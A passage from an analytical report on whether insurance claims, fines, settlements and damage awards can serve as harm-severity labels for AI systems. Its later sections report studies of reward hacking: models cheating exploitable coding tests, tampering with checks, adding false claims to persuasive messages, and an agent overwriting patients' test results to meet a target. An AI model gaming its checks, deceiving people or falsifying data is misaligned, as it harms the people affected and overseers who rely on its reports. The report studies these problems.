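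It is unclear how many customers have lost cover. US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed, but Lam didn't know in July how many insurers were using Verisk's. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, quotes Erin Kenneally as saying that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies. Kenneally also thinks that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, so she has a commercial interest in the problem.

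Some insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Big "I" describes one from Testudo for companies that use other firms' generative AI. It covers financial losses from AI errors, defamation, copyright infringement, injuries, property damage and leaked data. Testudo does not yet insure AI developers. Standalone AI policies have limits of up to $50 million, and Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest business users will need ten to a hundred times that much cover.

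These policies could eventually supply better labels, because each payment would be tied to a loss that the insurer had identified as AI-related. There have been few payments so far. Trout and colleagues call data on the cost of AI incidents scarce but quickly growing, and say that public incident databases rarely if ever include exact dollar costs. For the largest events, such as a failure in a model that many companies depend on, the reinsurer Gen Re says there is no frequency to observe and no distribution to fit. Researchers have had to invent losses instead. For example, in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI insurance market in which fixed rules set the cost of each failure.

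### Pricing an AI system by its features

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers can't wait for a long claims history, because AI changes too fast for old claims to predict new ones. They propose this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, and exposure is how much the customer uses the AI system. The next two factors adjust for the system's design and the industry it works in. Accumulation is an extra charge for failures that could hit many customers at once.

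Suppose an incident costs $50,000, happens once in 100,000 tasks, and the customer runs 10,000 tasks a year. The expected loss is $5,000 a year. With factors of 1.2 for the system, 1.5 for the sector and 1.1 for accumulation, and a 10% profit margin, the premium is $11,000. If better safeguards earned a 25% discount, the premium would fall to $8,250, but an incident would still cost $50,000. Cyber insurers offer discounts of this size, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on safety inspections.

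In this approach, the severity estimate would be a much better label than the premium. Insurers would base part of the estimate on similar losses that didn't involve AI. If a chatbot copies a copyrighted text, the legal cost should be close to that of an employee doing the same. The rest would come from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Testers can estimate how bad an incident could get by finding the most sensitive data an agent will leak or the largest payment it will make without permission. Separate tests under normal conditions would measure how often the system fails.

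This is a proposal, and its corresponding author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which publishes a certification standard for AI agents. The report's survey figures suggest that underwriters overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. Nearly half of the surveyed members of the Lloyd's market thought their customers managed it adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Underwriters may have picked customers who manage the risk better than most, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference.

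### Pricing what an agent did

The triage method from Xu and colleagues is also a pricing method, and it goes further by scoring each step an agent takes. The score for a whole task is:

risk score = 0.60 × average step score + 0.40 × average of the worst fifth of steps

The second term is meant to stop a long run of harmless steps from hiding a dangerous one, but it only partly works. Suppose an agent reads 99 files, each scoring 0, and then deletes a database, which scores 0.9. The average is 0.009, the worst 20 steps average 0.045, and the risk score is about 0.023. With the paper's default settings, the estimated chance of a loss is 5.4%, compared with 4.7% for an agent that only read files. The deletion counts for more in the severity estimate, which depends on the most exposed step.

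In one worked example, an agent repairs a program and then changes a live database without a trial run. Xu and colleagues put the loss at stake at $29,200, which is the only figure in the example that estimates severity. They put the probability of that loss at 22%, for an expected loss of $6,453. They add a charge for bad outcomes and a small fee, which brings the premium to $12,324.

The 22% probability depends on how one counts the worst fifth of steps. The task has ten steps, so the worst fifth should be two, with scores of 0.621 and 0.081, but the calculation uses only 0.621. Averaging the two scores would lower the probability to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800.

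In a simulated portfolio, charging every customer the same premium missed the "true" expected loss by an average of $17,700. Pricing each task by its steps and its customer reduced the average error to $569.

The simulation made this easier than it would be in practice. For each task, the program drew a hidden probability of failure, then generated the step scores from that probability plus a little random noise. It calculated the true loss by multiplying the same probability by a fixed average severity for that type of task. The small error shows that the method can recover a risk that the researchers built into the data, but not that real agents' logs contain as much information. The method's modest accuracy at spotting failures in real coding logs suggests that they contain less.

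The test shows even less about severity. All tasks of the same type had the same severity in the "true" losses, so a pricing method had no differences to find within a type. Elsewhere in the method, severity depends heavily on assumed customer profiles, with average assets at risk of $2,000 for a customer who only looks things up and $250,000 for a financial business. It makes sense that the same deletion would do more damage at the financial business, but the researchers chose the amounts.

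Xu and colleagues also priced real coding logs for financial customers, a type of customer they had left out of the calibration. The average error fell by 69%, from $6,080 to $1,890, but the test used only 41 logs, and the target losses again came from the researchers' rules. In the expert audit, reviewers marked the reasoning behind the loss as fully sound in 53.7% of cases and at least partly sound in all of them, but they didn't test the dollar amounts.

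## What do fines, settlements and damages say about harm?

Courts and regulators attach sums of money to many harms that insurers exclude. These sums are often public, but they serve different purposes. Compensatory damages are meant to equal the victim's loss. Fines and punitive damages (money a court adds on top of compensation) are meant to deter and condemn. A settlement is a bargain between parties who don't know how a court would rule.

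Suppose a company causes $1 million of harm, so full compensation is $1 million. If regulators catch only one offender in ten, the fine should be $10 million under the standard economic theory of deterrence. If a victim has a 10% chance of winning in court, the two sides might settle for $100,000. The largest of these price labels is 100 times the smallest, for the same harm. Compensation comes closest to measuring severity, but it has flaws, such as tying damages for an injury to the victim's lost earnings.

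### Why a fine can exceed the harm

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker started with a case in which the state catches every offender at no cost. The best fine then equals the harm done by one more offence, so it would make a good severity label. If catching offenders costs money, the fine should also cover that cost.

In practice, many offenders escape. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a dictionary entry on the economics of enforcement, show how this changes the fine. Let h be the harm, p the chance of being caught and f the fine. A person who is neutral about risk compares the gain from an offence with the expected fine, p × f. Society is better off if people commit the offence only when their gain exceeds the harm, so the expected fine should equal the harm:

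p × f = h, and therefore f = h / p

In the example above, f is $10 million. A developer who used it as a severity label would overstate the harm tenfold.

Dividing by p can also reverse a ranking. The fine for a $5 million harm that regulators always detect should be $5 million, half the $10 million fine for the $1 million harm that they detect one time in ten. The developer could multiply each fine by p to recover the harm, but p is hard to estimate because nobody has a count of undetected offences. Averaged over all offences of the second kind, the fine would equal the $1 million harm, since nine offenders out of ten pay nothing, but a dataset of enforcement decisions includes only the offenders who were fined.

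The chance of being caught also seems to vary with severity. Using 1960 data, Becker compared seven US felonies and found that the more serious ones had longer prison terms and higher conviction rates. If regulators likewise detect serious corporate offences more often, fines based on h / p (harm divided by the chance of being caught) would understate the gap between minor and serious harms.

The formula assumes that p is fixed. If the state can choose p, it can double the fine, halve the number of inspections and keep the same expected fine at a lower cost. Repeating this pushes the fine up to the most that an offender can pay. If the state did this for every offence, all fines would be at the maximum and would contain no information about severity.

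Polinsky and Shavell give two reasons why the state shouldn't set the maximum penalty for every offence. First, a police officer at the roadside can catch people for littering as well as speeding, so the state can't choose a separate probability of detection for each offence, and the best fine rises with harm until it reaches the maximum. Second, offenders choose between offences, and a kidnapper who already faces the maximum sentence has no legal reason to spare the victim. Both arguments suggest that the order of penalties is more informative about harm than their size, at least among offences with similar chances of detection.

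Many fines don't require any harm. A regulator can fine a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank, whether or not the tank leaks. If the tank has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million spill, the expected harm is $10,000, and with a 10% chance of detection the fine should be $100,000. If the regulator instead fined only companies whose tanks leaked, with the same chance of detection, the fine should be $10 million. The smaller fine reflects risk because it includes the probability of a spill. Fines under the EU AI Act are mostly of this kind, since regulators can fine companies for breaking its rules even if nobody was hurt.

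The same theory separates punishment from compensation. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. In the example, the defendant would pay $1 million in compensation and $9 million in punitive damages. If courts followed this rule, a developer could use the compensation as the price label and drop the punitive damages. A regulator's fine isn't divided into compensation and punishment.

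### Ceilings that rise with turnover

The formula h / p does not depend on the size of the company, but legislators often make fines depend on it. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, sets two maximum fines. The maximum is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover for serious breaches, and €10 million or 2% for lesser ones, whichever is higher in each case.

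The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has the same structure. It caps fines at €35 million or 7% of turnover for prohibited uses of AI, and at €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. For small and medium-sized companies, however, the lower of the two figures applies.

| Worldwide turnover | GDPR ceiling, serious breach | AI Act ceiling, prohibited use |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million (small company) | €20 million | €700,000 |
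| €1 billion | €40 million | €70 million |
| €100 billion | €4 billion | €7 billion |

Under the GDPR, the maximum fine for the same breach is €40 million at one company and €4 billion at another. Company size also determines whether the GDPR offence or the AI Act offence carries the higher maximum fine. The AI Act maximum is higher for a large company, but for a small company the GDPR maximum is almost 29 times as high.

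Turnover has some bearing on harm, because a company with more customers can usually hurt more people, but the ceiling is the same whether a breach exposes one customer or all of them. Tying the ceiling to turnover is probably meant to stop large companies from treating fines as a minor expense. In 2017, before the GDPR took effect, the French regulator fined Facebook €150,000, the most it could impose, for tracking users for advertising. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) puts the equivalent figure under the GDPR at between €800 million and €1.6 billion, at least 5,000 times as much for the same conduct.

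When regulators set a fine under Article 83 of the GDPR, they must consider how many people the breach affected and how much damage those people suffered, both of which relate to severity. They must also consider whether the company acted intentionally, whether it had broken the rules before and how well it cooperated.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a survey by the law firm DLA Piper that put total GDPR fines at about €7.1 billion by January 2026. Ireland's regulator had imposed about €4.04 billion of this, so a model trained on raw amounts would mostly learn how one regulator sets fines. The largest fines were for sending data abroad and for problems with consent to advertising, not for security breaches. A model could therefore rate moving people's data to a company's own servers in another country as more harmful than letting criminals steal it.

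Courts can also annul fines after regulators announce them. In March 2026, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon and sent the case back to the regulator, because the regulator had not assessed whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, and had not considered the full range of other remedies. The price label for this conduct would be €746 million in a dataset compiled in February and missing from one compiled in April, even though the court agreed that Amazon had broken the rules.

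### Can a model predict the fine?

Ruohonen and Hjerppe (2020), in *Predicting the Amount of GDPR Fines*, trained models on 154 early GDPR decisions. One set of features used 49 yes-or-no variables to record which articles of the law each decision cited, the year, the country and the offender's sector. Another set counted the words in the decisions, which the researchers had machine-translated into English. They held back 20% of the cases for testing and tried three kinds of regression on the logarithm of the fine.

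The best models had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 in natural logarithms, so a typical prediction was off by a factor of about four. For a €20,000 fine, a model might predict €5,000 or €80,000. Ruohonen and Hjerppe call this performance decent. Since most fines in the data were between about €400 and €163,000, the models could at least tell small fines from large ones. But the two models whose predictions they plotted severely underestimated the one €5 million fine in the test set.

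The 49 simple variables did slightly better than the text. *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020) extended the study to 294 decisions, and there the text did better. Ruohonen and Hjerppe describe the average error in that study as less than ten euros, which is hard to believe for fines of this size. They seem to have converted a logarithmic error into euros, when they should have converted it into a ratio. An error of 2 on the logarithmic scale, the upper bound they give, would put a prediction off by a factor of about seven.

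The features that explain the fines matter more for severity labels. In the extended study, the articles a company had broken explained only 14% of the variation in the logarithm of the fines, after adjusting for the number of variables. Adding the country, year and sector raised this to 51%, though sector contributed little. Where and when a regulator imposed a fine therefore explained more of the variation than which rules the company broke. Some of the difference between countries may reflect different kinds of cases, but Ruohonen and Hjerppe also point to large differences in regulators' staffing and in how they interpret the law.

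Security failures did lead to higher fines in the first study, and by more than the researchers realised. They read the coefficient of 1.52 for the GDPR's security article as a 1.5% increase. But the regression used the natural logarithm of the fine, so the coefficient means that fines in decisions citing the article were about 4.6 times as high as those in otherwise similar decisions. The fines may therefore contain more information about severity than the paper suggests, though this estimate comes from a small sample.

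The text models' success is hard to interpret, because the regulator who chose the fine also wrote the decision. An official who has chosen a large fine will probably describe the offence in serious terms. An ordinary incident report doesn't contain this clue, so a model trained on regulators' decisions could do much worse on incidents that no regulator has assessed.

*A Personal data Value at Risk Approach* (2024) suggests labelling each argument that a regulator gives for the size of a fine. In its example, the UK's 2020 fine against the hotel company Marriott, the argument that the breach affected an extremely large number of people gets a weight of 5. A developer could then keep the arguments about harm and discard those about cooperation or past offences, but would still rely on regulators to state their real reasons.

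Ruohonen and Hjerppe warned that their predictions would fail if regulators began to impose billion-euro fines. Regulators imposed fines totalling about €1.2 billion in 2025, so a model trained on the early decisions would predict current fines poorly, even for the same offences.

### Juries agree on outrage but not on dollars

Punitive damages can show how people turn a judgement about wrongdoing into money. For *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) asked 899 people eligible for jury service to judge cases in which a company's product had injured someone. They compared judgements of how outrageous the company's behaviour was, how severely it deserved punishment and how much it should pay in punitive damages. The outrage and punishment scales were bounded at both ends, but the dollar awards had no upper limit. The researchers then combined individual answers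 to estimate what different kinds of juries would decide.

People largely agreed about outrage and punishment, but not about dollar awards. Simulated juries made up of only men, only women, only rich people, only poor people, or only members of one racial group ranked the cases similarly. But according to Sunstein, the award chosen by one group of six or 12 people poorly predicted what another group of the same size would choose.

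Sunstein attributes the problem to "scaling without a modulus", which means asking people for numbers without giving them a reference point. Suppose each jury has a stable sense of how bad a case is, but its own idea of how many dollars go with each point of badness:

award = dollars per point × badness

Suppose Jury A awards $1 million per point of severity and Jury B awards $100,000. Jury A would award $3 million in a 3-point case, and Jury B would award $500,000 in a 5-point case. Both juries would agree that the second case is worse, yet its award is one-sixth as large. A single jury hearing both cases would have given the worse one the larger award, but real juries normally decide only one case.

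A bounded scale gives people some of the reference points that dollar awards lack. On a scale from 0 to 6, they know that 0 is for conduct that deserves no punishment and 6 is for the worst conduct. Nobody knows what dollar award the worst conduct deserves, and a few juries that assign very high dollar amounts to each point can produce enormous awards. A smaller problem is that people who judge a case in isolation tend to place it near the middle of a bounded scale, which makes mild and serious cases look more alike.

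In a follow-up study, Kahneman and colleagues gave cases to over 500 mock juries with more than 3,000 members in total. Deliberation made the awards more erratic, with large awards becoming much larger and small ones smaller. This suggests that a developer collecting dollar labels would do better to take the median of people's separate answers than to ask a committee for one figure.

Real awards vary widely too. Sunstein and colleagues cite research on 47 counties in 11 states, where the median award ranged from less than $10,000 in some counties to $204,000 in San Diego. Different counties hear different cases, so this isn't clear evidence of inconsistency. Eisenberg and colleagues studied real awards and argued that their unpredictability had been overstated, because facts about a case predict the logarithm of the award fairly well. Sunstein and colleagues accept this result but reply that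 the amount in dollars is what matters to defendants and plaintiffs.

In training, the logarithms of punitive awards may be enough to rank them, but a harm penalty in a system's reward must be in dollars, and using dollars would bring back the erratic variation in the awards.

The experiments warrant caution, partly because Exxon paid for the 1997 study while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, although the researchers say the company bears no responsibility for their conclusions. The cases were also about defective products, and Sunstein and colleagues say it is an open question whether people would agree as much about sexual harassment or racial discrimination.

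Even if people agreed perfectly about outrage, their outrage wouldn't measure the severity of harm, because it is mainly about conduct. A company that knowingly sold a dangerous toy might cause more outrage than one whose honest mistake killed ten people. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), a more technical account of the research, reports that the injured person's degree of harm did have a pronounced effect on the dollar awards. But so did the size of the company, as with fines tied to turnover.

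### The price of a pirated book

Anthropic's settlement with authors shows how a law can affect a price even when no court applies it. On July 20, 2026, a federal judge in California gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement over books that the company had downloaded from pirate libraries (*Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026, from the Authors Guild, which represents writers). That is about $3,000 for each of the 482,460 works on the settlement's list.

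US copyright law lets owners of registered works claim statutory damages without proving any loss. The law sets the usual minimum at $750 per work and the maximum for deliberate infringement at $150,000. For all the works on the list, the total would be between $362 million and $72 billion. The settlement is about four times the minimum and one-fiftieth of the maximum.

Some authors objected that $3,000 was too little compared with $150,000. The court replied that a trial was risky. The authors could have lost and received nothing, and an appeal court might have found a multibillion-dollar award unconstitutional. If both sides care only about the average outcome and ignore legal costs, a settlement should be near:

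settlement = chance of winning × expected award

A $3,000 settlement is consistent with a 2% chance of winning $150,000 or a 40% chance of winning $7,500. Without knowing what the two sides expected, a developer can't work out the likely award, let alone the harm. A low chance of winning in court also reduces a settlement, whereas a low chance of detection raises the recommended fine.

The payment per work is a poor measure of differences in harm between books. A bestseller and an obscure textbook receive the same share, whatever sales each author lost. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent identifier, and its owner had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. The *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), which the authors' lawyers submitted in March, explains that registration gives access to statutory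 damages and makes ownership easier to establish. An author who missed the registration deadline could have suffered the same loss but would get nothing from this settlement, though they keep the right to sue separately.

Each claimant's payment also depends on how many others file claims. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports claims for 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. After $101.6 million in legal fees and about $15 million in administrative costs, roughly $3,140 remains for each claimed work. Participation in class actions is often below 10%. If owners had claimed only 10% of the listed works, about $28,700 would have remained for each.

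The settlement covers Anthropic's past downloading and copying of the books, but not anything its models produce. It also requires the company to destroy the pirated files. Anthropic says it did not use the two pirate libraries to train any commercially released model. The $1.5 billion is therefore not an estimate of the harm that AI systems do to authors, although someone using a dataset that recorded only the companies, the subject and the sum could easily mistake it for one.

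### Fines based on estimated harm

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a system, which he calls fine-insured bounties, in which fines would match harm much more closely. In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that everyone should have to buy insurance covering at least a few million dollars of legal liability. Courts could then punish almost every crime with a fine, which the insurer would pay. Private bounty hunters would gather evidence, prosecute offenders and be paid for each conviction.

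To set each fine, officials would estimate the harm to society, divide it by the chance of catching the offender, and add the cost of enforcement. Insurers would then have a reason to prevent crimes whenever prevention costs less than the harm. For example, an insurer might offer lower premiums to customers who accept monitoring.

If officials published their estimates of harm separately from their estimates of the chance of detection, developers could use the harm estimates as severity labels. But those labels would come from officials, not from the market. Insurers would compete to predict how often their customers offend, and would take the size of the fine as given. If officials valued a privacy breach at $1,000 when it did $50,000 of harm, insurers could still price the cover perfectly, and nobody would lose money because of the error.

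The amounts paid could also differ from the official values. Hanson's *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* notes that a fine should usually be much larger than the bounty, which gives an insurer and a bounty hunter an incentive to make a private deal. In an example from *The Catches*, on the website Extinction Bounties, which promotes using this kind of system against dangerous AI development, a laboratory facing a $50 million fine, of which the hunter would receive $10 million, offers the hunter $15 million to keep quiet. The laboratory saves $35 million, the hunter gets $5 million more than the bounty, and the public record shows no offence.

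Hanson's answer is to prohibit most contact between hunters and insurers when fines are far above bounties. But a hunter who saw someone preparing a crime could then no longer sell the insurer a warning, and might wait for the crime to happen. Hanson would also reduce the fine for offenders who turn themselves in quickly, because such crimes are easier to catch. This makes sense for deterrence, but it would give the same harm two prices.

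*The Catches* also warns that opportunists might make false accusations, although they would earn nothing without a conviction. It adds that researchers might avoid useful work, including work on AI safety, if the fines were huge and the rules vague. Hanson accepts that badly set liability can do great harm, for example by making companies too cautious.

For the largest harms, the formula produces fines that nobody could pay. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* multiplies 8.2 billion people by $10 million per life. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction then has an expected harm of $82 billion, before counting future generations. Dividing by a 10% chance of detection would raise the fine to $820 billion.

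The website's author concludes that much smaller fines would be enough, because a talented young researcher has other careers to choose from and wouldn't risk even a $1 million fine. The author may well be right that this would deter researchers, but the proposed fine is 82,000 times smaller than the expected harm, and its size depends on what would make a researcher choose another job.

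## What happens when a system follows a money label?

The best-documented case comes from US health care, where an algorithm used the cost of treating patients as a stand-in for how ill they were. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, who studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it learned from and what later happened to the patients. Outside researchers rarely get this much access.

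Health systems run care programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use algorithms to find the patients most likely to benefit. By industry estimates, such tools scored roughly 200 million people a year in the United States. In the health system the study covered, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

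The algorithm used one year of insurance records, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the next year. Cost was a convenient label because insurance records already contain it and sicker patients cost more on average.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Black and white patients with equal scores later had nearly the same medical costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, and in the top 5% of scores they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the algorithm against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have concluded that it treated both groups fairly.

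But at equal scores, Black patients were sicker than white patients. They had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The reason is that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time away from work and children, and that discrimination and distrust of doctors also reduce care. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. Undertreatment means a low q in the price formula from the start of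 this report, because an untreated illness produces no bill.

Even a perfect forecast of cost would have ranked Black patients as healthier than they were, so the problem was the label rather than the model's accuracy.

To measure the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated a fairer list. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no algorithm could have used. The increase therefore shows how large the bias was, but a new algorithm wouldn't necessarily achieve it.

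A more realistic test trained three new models in the same way on different labels. These were the results for the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

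Avoidable cost, which covers emergency visits and hospital stays, is still a money label, but switching to it closed more than half of the gap in the last column. The choice of which costs to count therefore matters a good deal.

Human review corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. Reviewers might also fail to correct errors in risk triage based on price labels, because they would start from a list already ranked using those labels.

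### Replications and replies

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the data and the training method but changed the label to an index that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The replication is persuasive because the company had no obvious reason to confirm a flaw in its own product.

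New York's regulators also responded to the study by calling on Optum, the company behind the algorithm, to stop using it or provide evidence against the findings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

Adding predictors can worsen the effect of a bad label. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost on a synthetic version of the study's data. One used 150 predictors, including past costs and demographic details, and the other used 128 that described only current health. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. Past spending helps to predict future spending, but partly because it reflects who has good access to care.

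Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove a general condition for when this happens. In the simplest case, an extra input worsens a model's estimates of the true outcome if it helps predict the label but has no relation to that outcome once the other inputs are known. For example, a model will predict insurance claim payments better if it knows each victim's policy limit. But if two victims with different limits suffer the same harm, knowing the limits makes the model's estimates of severity worse.

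Spotting a bad label may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) revisited the health-cost case and found that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. But this check requires already having the better label for those patients, and many incidents with a price have no other measure of harm.

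### From predicting a label to lowering it

The health algorithm only predicted costs and could not change them. An AI system rewarded for lower harm costs can choose between actions, so training will favour actions whose price is low for reasons other than causing little harm.

Suppose an AI agent can finish a task in two ways. Action A does $100,000 of harm to one insured firm, which claims all of it. Action B costs 50,000 people $10 each, or $500,000 in all, and nobody makes a claim. A system trained to lower claims picks B, which does five times as much harm. It would still pick B if 10% of the victims claimed, because B's recorded cost would be $50,000. A would look better only if more than 20% claimed. If the two actions are equally useful, the developer can't fix the problem by raising the penalty per dollar claimed, because B would still get the smaller penalty.

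A model that only predicted claims from the same kind of data could still be useful. If losses like B made up 1% of past incidents, a triage list based on claims would badly misplace about one incident in a hundred. But a system that chooses actions to lower claims will pick B whenever it is available, so a rare error in the records can become the system's usual behaviour. Tests on past incidents would not reveal this, because those incidents happened before anyone trained such a system.

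The same problem arises with other prices. A price depends on the harm, the payer's share of it and the chance that someone will pursue a claim, and a system earns the same reward for lowering any of the three. The developer wants less harm, but the system can do just as well by shifting harm to people outside the transaction, or to people who are unlikely to notice a loss, complain or have insurance. These are probably often the people with the least money and the poorest access to help, as in the health study. This can happen without the system intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a lower recorded cost.

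Random errors also become more serious when a system chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose it chooses among 100 actions that all do the same harm, and the errors in their predicted costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms. The lowest prediction will typically be about 12 times too low. Choosing that action cuts the predicted cost by more than 90% but doesn't reduce the harm. The models that predicted GDPR fines had even larger errors. If the actions differed greatly in harm, choosing the lowest prediction would still reduce harm on average, but by less than predicted.

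### Experiments with flawed rewards

Reward hacking is when a system raises its reward by exploiting flaws in the measure instead of doing what the developer wanted. According to the history in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), researchers described it as a practical safety problem in 2016 and defined it formally in 2022. Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that it increases as training optimises harder for an imperfect measure. Those studies are now mainly of historical interest, but newer experiments have found similar behaviour in language models that write sales pitches, fix code and work as agents.

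El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closest to using money as a reward. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training reinforced the version that most of them preferred. The results below come from a method in which the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

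El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals in head-to-head contests, where 50% is a tie, and had another model check the messages for false claims:

| Model and task | Win rate against the original | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% and 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% and 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% and 7.2% |
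| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% and 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% and 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% and 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The simulated audience rewarded persuasive messages, and the reward did not account for harm to customers who bought a product because of a false description.

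Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and the paper's summary overstates the sales result. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised deception by only 5.7%. False claims also became less common in Llama's social media posts. The sales gain seems real, as people chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the original's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

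The effects are larger in coding, where a model can often pass a test without solving the problem. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with exploitable tests. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate on these tasks rose from 3% to 38% after the training.

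The researchers also tried to prevent this by first training the model on written principles, one of which was never to game an evaluation. The model still learned to cheat on the coding tasks, and continuing to reward it for following the principles did not reduce the cheating. On simpler text tasks, models with this earlier training cheated less often than the model without it. A developer who trained a system to lower claims and also told it not to shift harm onto others might likewise find that the instruction helps on some tasks but not others.

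Models that learn to cheat in training can also cheat on other tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to tamper with the check on a number puzzle then used a different trick on a standard coding test. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests showed signs of this trick.

One partial remedy is to close the loopholes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested agents that use software tools and found that securing the test environment cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points without making the agents less accurate. That was a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. But developers can lock a file or hide an answer in a test environment because they control it, and they don't control whether 50,000 strangers will each file a claim for $10.

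Additional reinforcement learning (training by reward) may greatly increase a model's exploit rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, cites rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with this additional training, on tasks that involved tools. *EvalSafetyGap* calls this suggestive evidence from a single family of models and warns that such rates depend heavily on the tasks and the software around the model.

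Laws and contracts have loopholes too. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in regulated settings can lead a model to exploit gaps in the rules without being told to, because this raises its reward. Fines and insurance claims depend on written rules, so this result is especially relevant to price labels.

A numerical target alone can lead an AI system to break rules, even without further training. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 40 office-style tasks, each with a performance target that conflicted with a rule. In one task, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. The agent declared the other 25 patients' test results to be data errors and overwrote them.

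A panel of AI judges found deliberate violations in at least 25% of runs for nine of the 12 models, and in 62.8% for the worst, Grok-4.20. Claude Opus 4.7 had none in 80 runs, so this behaviour is not inevitable, at least under this kind of pressure. But the tests measured how models respond to a target in their instructions. A model that ignores a bad target there might still change its behaviour after thousands of rounds of training on one.

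None of these experiments rewarded a model according to real claims, fines or bounties, and there seems to be no published test of a reward model trained on them. The experiments make it likely that a system trained to lower such prices would learn to exploit the difference between price and harm. They can't show how quickly this would happen or how much harm it would do.

### Insurance contracts that resist gaming

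An insurer could try to write a contract that makes gaming unprofitable. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) models a company that pays its insurer a toll for each risky action its AI agent takes. The company knows the terms and tries to get the most value from the agent after paying for cover.

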